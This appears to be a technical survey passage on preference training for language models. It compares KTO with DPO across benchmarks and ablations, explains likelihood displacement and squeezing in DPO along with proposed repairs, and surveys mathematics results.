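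After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the lead was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models there was no significant difference. The smaller models were a weak test because, in the same set-up, DPO and three other methods gained almost nothing over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which leaves little room for one preference method to beat another.

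The larger gaps come from a different model, a version of Mistral-7B that had gone through SFT on UltraChat. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave it one pass through UltraFeedback with each method:

| Test | SFT (start) | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
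| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions on a passage, in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

KTO's lead over DPO is large on the first three tests and less than a point on MMLU and HumanEval. On TyDiQA, KTO scored about 5 points below both DPO and the starting model. The version of KTO trained on half the data had no such drop, so the loss function is probably not the cause.

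Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point. The full test has 1,319 problems, which would produce less regular numbers, so the scores probably come from a sample of 200. At that size, the standard error of a score near 50 is about 3.5 points. KTO's lead of 13.5 points over DPO amounts to 27 problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of 3 or 4 points in this column mean very little.

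Human judges also preferred KTO. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset with each method, then had paid workers compare the models' answers with the dataset's own on 214 prompts that needed no special expertise. The KTO model won 72.9% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

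### Breaking up the pairs

All of this data began as preference pairs, so KTO might have benefited from seeing both answers to each prompt, even in separate records. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, either the good one or the bad one (last column of the table). KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, against 40.0 for DPO with the full pairs. On OpenAssistant, keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data but lowered KTO's win rate only from 65.2% to 63.1%. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 63.1% from DPO's 60.0%.

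*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also tested imbalanced data, because real feedback may contain far more complaints than praise. The experiment discarded up to 90% of the good answers from Llama-7B's training data, which left one for every ten bad ones, and raised $\lambda_D$, the weight on good answers, to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still matched or beat DPO trained on the complete pairs.

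These controls are good evidence that the KTO loss does not require both answers to a prompt. They are weaker evidence about everyday feedback, because an answer was still labelled good for beating another answer to the same prompt. Users who click thumbs-down make no such comparison, and they differ in what makes them click. None of the paper's experiments used such clicks, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list tests in real deployments as future work.

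### Doing without SFT

KTO is also the strongest candidate to replace the SFT stage. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, which was not true of any other method in the study. Without SFT first, models trained with DPO wrote much longer answers and tended to ramble, sometimes inventing whole conversations with the user, while KTO kept answers at roughly their previous length.

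A model that skips the SFT stage can still learn from demonstrations through KTO. The SFT targets in these experiments were a subset of the chosen answers, and KTO also trains the model towards chosen answers. KTO can therefore teach the model some of what SFT would, in the same training run.

The researchers later published results for newer models with tuned settings. Llama-3 8B scored 57.9 on GSM8K with KTO alone and 60.2 with SFT first, and its BIG-Bench Hard score was about 65 either way. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct had already been instruction-tuned by its maker, so its runs tested whether further SFT helped. The extra SFT changed its GSM8K score by less than a point. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model scored 32.4 with the extra SFT and only 20.4 without it, although β also differed between the two runs. KTO can evidently replace SFT on some models and tests, but not on all.

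Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight losses related to DPO and KTO on Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them benefited from SFT beforehand. After SFT on just 5–10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples, most reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they reached after SFT on the full dataset.

### Which part of the loss does the work

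To find out why KTO worked, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of it at a time and repeated the UltraFeedback experiment:

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.1, $\lambda_D$ = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO's curve, $\log\sigma$, in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
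| No reference model, $\lambda_D$ = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| $\lambda_D$ = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| $\lambda_D$ = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |

The KTO version with DPO's curve is the best evidence that the curve's shape matters. It trained on single labels, like standard KTO, yet it scored within 2.5 points of DPO on all six tests in the earlier table. If the form of the data explained the gap between KTO and DPO, changing the curve should not have closed it.

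The case for the reference point is much weaker. Fixing $z_0$ at zero lowers the GSM8K score by an amount within the noise of a 200-problem test. It lowers the BIG-Bench Hard score by only half as much as raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, a value within the range that the researchers recommend. Since a change to a recommended setting can lower the score more, the smaller drop in one run doesn't establish much about the reference point.

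The curve also seems to matter little when there are no bad answers to learn from. In a separate experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO and SFT to train models on the same data, which contained only good answers. Over six tests, KTO averaged 31.1 with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, while SFT averaged 29.7.

### When annotators contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for KTO's success, which is that real preference data contains contradictions. Their theorem on this, by which the ideal KTO policy always follows the majority while the ideal DPO policy may not, rests on a short calculation. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. Splitting the pairs gives $a$ the label "desirable" a fraction $p$ of the time, and $b$ the rest of the time. With $u = \beta(h_\theta - z_0)$ for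 each answer and both weights equal to λ, the KTO loss on the two answers adds up to

$$\lambda\left[1 - (2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_a) - \sigma(u_b)\big)\right]$$

Since $2p-1$ is positive, the loss falls whenever $u_a$ rises or $u_b$ falls, and the two sides never balance. The size of the majority only scales the loss.

The theorem depends on equal weights. If the weights are unequal, the loss pushes $b$ down only when $p\lambda_U$ is greater than $(1-p)\lambda_D$. At the top of the recommended range, where $\lambda_D$ is 1.5 times $\lambda_U$, this requires a majority of more than 60%. With a smaller majority, KTO pushes both answers up, though it pushes $a$ harder.

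Based on this analysis, the researchers recommend KTO when feedback arrives as single labels, especially if good and bad labels are unequal in number. For pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the preferences are clean and consistent, because KTO may underfit. If the preferences are noisy or contradictory, as in most public datasets, they expect KTO to do better, and they think this is why it did so in their experiments. KTO should therefore lose its lead when the labels are consistent, which readers can check against later studies.

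### What tuning changes

Ethayarajh and colleagues tuned some settings, such as β, but ran every method at DPO's default learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This probably held KTO back, since they report that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's best rate, and they now recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The DPO runs may not have had the best settings either. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which they had found to work best in most cases. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same two datasets, UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, and found that DPO gave its best conversational results with β at 0.005.

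Their study is the most careful test of the general question, although it does not include KTO by name. It compares four pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between two answers (DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model), with four pointwise losses, which score each answer separately. For each one, the researchers tried at least six values of β, most of them at several learning rates. One of the pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is

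$$-\sigma\left(\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)\right) + \sigma\left(\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

APO-Zero's loss is KTO's loss on a split pair with the reference point $z_0$ set to zero and both λ set to 1, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Its results are therefore close to results for KTO, unless the reference point matters more than the ablation suggests.

On Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests with a language model as judge, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise losses 13.5 to 17.3. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. Mistral-7B showed the same split. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the two groups overlapped, and on a simple summarisation task APO-Zero had the highest score of all eight.

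The researchers repeated the comparison on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. These are average scores over six tests, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| SFT, then APO-Zero | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| SFT, then the other pairwise losses | 28.9–30.0 | 31.5–32.8 |
| SFT, then the other pointwise losses | 28.6–29.4 | 30.8–31.0 |

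The pairwise losses again lead clearly only on the larger model. Even there, APO-Zero achieved more than three quarters of DPO's gain over SFT, so choosing between these losses matters much less than adding a preference stage at all. (That stage also brought new data, so the rejected answers may not deserve credit for the whole gain.)

KTO's recommended learning rate is higher than any that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, but this probably doesn't explain APO-Zero's deficit, because the lowest rate they tried worked best for it in five of the six set-ups. The best values of β are more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, APO-Zero did best with β at 0.003, where an answer with a log-ratio of −60 keeps 99% of its maximum gradient weight. At β = 0.1 it would keep about 1%. The tuned version therefore lacked most of the saturation that is supposed to protect KTO from bad labels.

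Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses make a model use capacity on fitting differences between prompts as well as on ranking answers. Some prompts have higher log-ratios than others for good and bad answers alike. A shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss keeps pushing each answer up or down even after the model ranks the pair correctly. Larger models have enough capacity to do both on easy tasks, and small models have too little for either on hard ones, so the gap between the two kinds of loss should appear between these extremes. Experiments with tiny artificial networks support this account, but the researchers classified the language tasks as easy or hard partly from the results. KTO's reference point would not solve the problem, because all prompts in a batch share the same one.

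The study used only paired data, so training with each pointwise loss included both answers to every prompt. Its results give developers who already have pairs a reason to prefer DPO, which developers with only single labels cannot use.

### Direct comparisons since 2025

Few later studies compare KTO itself with DPO on the same data. Saeidi and colleagues, who also used UltraFeedback, found KTO the strongest of four preference methods, but Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that Saeidi's team kept β fixed. According to the *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), however, the developers of this small open model tried both methods on a mixture of preference datasets and chose DPO because it consistently gave better results and more appropriate answers.

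Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, included SFT as well. Their pairs set a preferred behaviour against a discouraged one in each of 22 Arab countries, on matters such as business dress or holding hands in public. They trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs plus an earlier cultural dataset, and GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 5:

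| Model and language | Before | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 3.40 | 4.04 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.1, Arabic | 3.15 | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Qwen2.5, English | 3.69 | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 3.98 | 3.57 | 4.25 | 4.47 |
| Jais, English | 3.74 | 4.62 | 4.60 | 3.86 |
| Jais, Arabic | 3.54 | 4.43 | 4.34 | 3.92 |

SFT came first in four rows and last in the other two. KTO won only with Qwen in Arabic, where SFT did damage. Liang and colleagues also trained on each dataset separately, and over all 18 combinations of model, language and data, DPO outscored KTO 14 times. Six of those wins came from Jais, a model built for Arabic, on which KTO did little. On multiple-choice questions about the same norms, DPO led KTO in 10 of 12 comparisons. (SFT used a different dataset there, so its lower scores say little about the method.)

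Liu and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create KTO, compared it with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the same learning rate for both methods within each variant, and for the fixed dataset this was the rate now recommended for KTO. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. "Humanline" stands for their modification, which limits how far single tokens can move and regularly updates the reference model:

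| Training data and loss | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 18.1 | 17.4 |
| Fixed dataset, humanline | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| New answers from the current model | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| New answers, humanline | 26.8 | 22.8 |

DPO leads in every row. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the gap in the last row is clearly larger than chance, and the four rows are too closely related to count as separate confirmations. Still, the result fits the prediction about clean data, because a single reward model scored all the answers, which makes the preferences between them consistent.

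Training on fresh answers improved both methods by more than the gap between them. In the online version of KTO, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and the reward model scored them. If the best and worst answers to a prompt had sufficiently different scores, the researchers kept those two and labelled them good and bad. They trained the model on these answers, then repeated the process with the updated model. Labelling answers by whether their scores passed fixed thresholds worked less well. This is probably because a threshold labels most answers to an easy prompt good and most answers to a hard one bad, so the label partly reflects the prompt's difficulty. Labels based on users' clicks may have the same flaw. A developer who can sample several answers to each prompt therefore has reason to compare them before labelling, even when training with KTO.

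## Why DPO can make a good answer less likely

DPO trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one, but it can do so while making the chosen answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

The DPO loss can decrease even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Each step pushes the chosen answer up with the same weight as it pushes the rejected one down. The chosen answer can still become less likely because all answers share the model's parameters, so a push on one answer also moves others, and because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

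### How preferring "No" can lead to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found displacement in about the simplest case there is, a single prompt with two one-token answers. The prompts were statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, the researchers trained each model with DPO on one random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average of the largest falls during training:

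| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement in the last row benign, because the probability moved to another way of writing the same answer. They call it catastrophic in the other three rows, because tokens with a different or opposite meaning gained probability. With only one prompt and one token, the displacement can't be due to limited model capacity, long answers or many training examples, which earlier work had blamed.

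The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden representation. Every token $z$ has its own list $W_z$, and its score is the dot product of the two. To widen the gap between a chosen token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

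Suppose for simplicity that each list is a single number, which places the tokens on a line from negative to positive. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by −1 − (−2) = +1:

| Token | Position | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 10% | 46% |

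"No" has gone from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen. But the direction from "Never" to "No" is also the direction towards "Yes". In a real model the lists have thousands of entries, and training also changes $W_w$, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its list resembles the rejected token's and the more the lists of other likely tokens line up with the difference between those two lists.

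For longer answers, the hidden representations matter as well. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The chosen answers became more likely in the low-scoring groups, but their probability fell further as the group's score increased. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these falls, so two answers can be worded quite differently and still interfere with each other.

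### Pushing down an unlikely answer

A second mechanism is the squeezing effect, named in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024). An SFT step raises the target token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Pushing a token down does the reverse, so the other tokens' scores rise, with the most likely token's score rising most.

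The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already improbable. Take four tokens, and apply one very large downward step to either the least or the most likely of them:

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D had almost no probability to begin with, but pushing it down still raised A by ten percentage points, most of which came from B and C. C lost a third of its probability, even though no one had marked it as bad and it may have been a good answer. Pushing A down instead spread its probability over all the alternatives.

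This side effect cancels out at the first token where the two answers differ. Both tokens follow the same text there, so pushing the chosen token up lowers the other tokens' scores by exactly as much as pushing the rejected token down raises them. After that point the preceding texts differ, so the pushes no longer cancel, and their effects spread to similar passages, including those in the chosen answer.

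Mathematics is especially prone to this because right and wrong solutions still share symbols and intermediate steps after they diverge. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the updates from preferred and rejected answers on three datasets. These updates opposed each other far more on MATH than on film reviews or general conversation, and on MATH the wrong solutions also had larger gradients than the right ones.

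Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation on six small models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, of paraphrases of both, and of unrelated text. DPO made all of these texts less likely. The rejected answers lost probability fastest, and paraphrases of the chosen answers lost it faster than the chosen answers did.

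To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position, given the prompt and the chosen answer up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data with DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. DPO was making the model more likely to write what it already tended to write, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference training.

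Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in three small code models. SFT steadily made the chosen programs more likely, while DPO lowered the likelihood of every program they tracked except the model's most likely one. Even when they ran SFT first, the chosen programs became less likely once DPO began.

### A gap without a limit

These side effects matter more because training doesn't stop once the model ranks a pair correctly. For a pair with a single label, the ideal gap between the two answers is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a dataset with only a few labels can make a preference look unanimous even if just 80% of people share it.

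β affects how fast the push fades, but it sets no stopping point. For a pair's loss to fall to 0.01, the gap between the log-ratios must reach about 46 with β = 0.1, and about 460 with β = 0.01. The chosen answer can supply only part of this, because an answer that starts at −40 can gain at most 40. The rejected answer can fall indefinitely, and any further widening has to come from there.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit a preference that always holds, but in practice it underfits, and because the rewards stay finite, the KL penalty still has some effect. Their remedy, IPO, gives the gap a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the first always wins, IPO with β = 1 stops when the first answer has a probability of 62%, while DPO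 keeps pushing it towards 100%.

A finite gap does not prevent displacement, though. With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 meet that target, but so do −8 and −13, so the IPO loss is just as low after both answers have become thousands of times less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, if the data leave some answers out, a policy can minimise the IPO loss while drifting without limit from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO in their one-token tests.

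### Does the chosen answer have to fall?

Some researchers have argued that it must. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument based on the average log-ratio of answers drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[h_\theta(x,y)\right] = -\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so training can't raise the average log-probability of the reference model's answers. The average is over all of those answers, so the chosen ones can still become more likely. For example, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one average −0.5, which satisfies the inequality.

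The argument does apply if the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes. SFT on those answers makes them more typical, which fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT before DPO makes the later fall in likelihood worse. DPO does not always cause displacement, since the chosen answers became more likely in the groups of pairs with low CHES scores.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim about what the loss permits. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL penalty is the sum of $t \log t$ over all answers, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Each answer's term is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so making an answer less likely reduces its own term until its probability is about 37% of the reference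 value. But other answers must then become more likely, and the increase in their terms normally outweighs that reduction.

However, the researchers prove that the DPO loss also follows from a problem whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The best policies for that problem cut both answers in a pair to at most 37% of their original probability if some answer outside the data earns at least as much reward. This condition is easy to meet because the data contains only two answers per prompt. Nothing in the loss distinguishes the intended problem from the flawed one, although the proof doesn't show that training will reach such a policy.

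Recent papers disagree about the cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to downward pushes that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart, because DPO doesn't damp their gradients enough. It argues that preference training is not inherently flawed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that pairs should be as distinct as possible. Both explanations could hold, since very similar pairs interfere through shared representations and very unlikely rejected answers cause squeezing.

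Even when the chosen answer's implicit reward is falling, the answer is still more likely than under the reference model as long as the reward is positive. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model this reward rose and then dropped to about +2, while the rejected answer's reached −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but the chosen answer's reward was still positive, so the answer had not been displaced by the definition of Razin and colleagues.

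### When the fall does harm

In open-ended conversation, a prompt may have thousands of good answers, and the chosen one is only an example. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's record on general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. Displacement is also no loss, and may even help, when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, as in delta learning. Yin and colleagues make a similar point about efficient code, where squeezing is useful if the model's most likely program is faster than the chosen one.

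*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the risk is greater in mathematics, because few answers are correct. But a correct solution can be worded in many ways, so it does no harm if "Twelve pens make four groups of three" becomes less likely because the model now writes "12 ÷ 3 = 4". The fall is harmful when the probability moves to wrong solutions. The chosen answer's log-probability alone doesn't show whether this has happened, so a developer has to sample new answers and check them.

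The clearest case of damage comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO to make them refuse more often, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

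For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and the one a reward model scored higher was labelled as preferred. Training on these pairs was like training on "No" over "Never", but with full-length answers, and probability again moved to the opposite answer, which here was compliance. When the researchers trained only on pairs with two compliant answers, the harm was similar.

### What SFT and KTO change

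SFT raises the probability of the demonstration directly and has no rejected answer to push down, so it neither widens the gap between the two without limit nor squeezes probability onto the answer that was already most likely. But it also makes answers that resemble the demonstration more likely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the rejected answers became slightly more likely early in SFT, and fell only later as the demonstrations took up more of the probability. The model also kept becoming more likely to respond to a question with the good answer to a different training question. They suggest that this is one source of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts from another.

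KTO gives each answer its own loss term, so the good answer's loss rises when its probability falls. This discourages the fall only weakly when the bad answer's probability also drops, because the bad answer's loss then falls. For the earlier log-ratios of +2 and −3, with β = 0.1 and $z_0$ = 1, the KTO losses add up to 0.876. If both log-probabilities drop by 10, the good answer's loss rises from 0.475 to 0.711 and the bad answer's falls from 0.401 to 0.198. The total rises by less than 4%, to 0.909, whereas DPO's loss would not change.

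Saturation makes a bigger difference. Suppose both log-ratios have fallen to −60. The gap between them is zero, as it was at the start of training, so DPO still pushes the good answer up and the bad answer down with a weight of 0.05. KTO's weight is about 0.0002, so it has almost stopped pushing either answer, which limits further damage but doesn't repair what has already happened.

KTO can also cause squeezing, at least early in training, because saturation has no effect at the start, even on answers that were already improbable. Razin and colleagues left displacement under KTO to future work, so this comparison is based on the form of the loss, not on measurements.

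### Repairs and what they cost

The most common repair adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

A joint fall of 10 then raises the loss by 10λ. But the model also has to keep imitating the chosen answers, which is undesirable if they are mediocre. Yin and colleagues vary the balance during training, using mostly SFT while the chosen answer is unlikely and shifting towards DPO as it becomes more likely.

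A model can still lose accuracy on other tasks when DPO includes an SFT term. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on questions about company filings, with λ = 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged per token. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but its accuracy at sorting requests into five categories, which the preference data did not cover, fell by 30 points. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so either part of the loss could have caused the drop.

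DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, steps in only when the chosen answer drops below its starting point. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the two log-ratios, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[h_w - h_l - \lambda \max(0, -h_w)\right]\right)$$

When $h_w$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the joint fall to −8 and −13 raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.854. The penalty protects only one particular text, so other good answers can still lose probability.

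Protecting the chosen answer does not guarantee better results. Oh and colleagues compared both repairs with plain DPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the SFT term lowered the average score from 47.9 to 45.3 for Qwen3-4B and made almost no difference for the other two models. DPO-Positive lowered the average for two of the three models, by as much as 4.6 points, and raised it by 1.6 points for the third.

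Oh and colleagues' own method extrapolates from the changes so far to reduce the push on wrong solutions before their probability has dropped much. When they applied it to a simpler objective that rewards right solutions and penalises wrong ones, the right solutions kept most of their probability and accuracy improved. Halving the penalty on every wrong solution did not help, which suggests that the timing of the push matters as well as its size.

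Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is lowest when an answer's probability has not changed. In effect, each answer gets its own β, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. They report less displacement and results competitive with DPO's on summaries and conversation.

Filtering the training data doesn't require changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did, but the rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. Computing the scores takes only one run of the model over the data, but filtering discards most of the pairs. For reasoning tasks, these may include the most instructive ones, where the two solutions differ by a single wrong step.

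On-policy data helps against squeezing, because a rejected answer that the model wrote itself is rarely very improbable. However, the developer must generate and judge new answers, and two answers from the same model are often alike. On-policy pairs also did not prevent the collapse in the refusal experiment.

Ren and Sutherland propose making the rejected answers more likely before DPO by running SFT on both answers in each pair. This also trains the model on worse answers, and before DPO the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

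## Results on mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so right and wrong solutions are easy to collect and their labels contain few errors. Preference training has had mixed results, even though these conditions should suit it. After DPO, one model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose by nine points, while another model's score on GSM8K fell by 61 points. The studies used different models and settings and made their preference pairs in very different ways.

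Preference pairs from general conversation are the least specific to mathematics. In the two earlier studies that trained SFT models on UltraFeedback, DPO raised GSM8K scores by about one and four points, although KTO raised them by 14.5 points in one of the studies. Researchers who care about mathematics usually build pairs in which the preferred solution has the right final answer and the rejected one has a wrong answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) calls this standard practice, because such labels are deterministic, while a judge model's labels would add noise.

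### Right solutions against wrong ones

Oh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, KTO and several variants on data of this kind. Each of three models wrote eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set. SFT followed an earlier method of training a model on its own correct solutions, while the other methods used the wrong solutions too. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

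| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT added 2 points, KTO 7.5 and DPO 9. SFT and DPO both used the model's own correct solutions, but DPO also used incorrect ones, which probably explains most of the difference between them. This is also one of the few tests of preference training as a replacement for SFT, because DPO and KTO started from the base model. But that model already solved 76% of GSM8K problems, so it had evidently learned to write out solutions during pretraining.

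On the other two models, SFT, DPO and KTO scored within a point of one another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained specifically for mathematics. Llama had already been instruction-tuned by its maker, and Oh and colleagues note that this model is known to gain less from further mathematical training. SFT was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because a model's own correct solutions contain little that is new to it. Solutions from a stronger teacher might have narrowed the gap.

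Ethayarajh and colleagues predicted that DPO would do better than KTO when labels are consistent, as they are when a program assigns them. These results support this prediction only slightly. DPO led by 1.6 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.3 on Llama, but KTO led by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

DPO also improved performance on code, raising Qwen3-4B-Base from 32.0 to 40.3 and Llama from 23.3 to 26.1 over three programming benchmarks. That comparison included no SFT model. This omission matters because SFT beat DPO on correctness in the code experiments by Yin and colleagues.

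### One mistake in a long solution

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, had much worse results with DPO. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT on large sets of synthetic mathematics problems. The table gives GSM8K scores for DPO and for two methods that treat the steps of a solution separately:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
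|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
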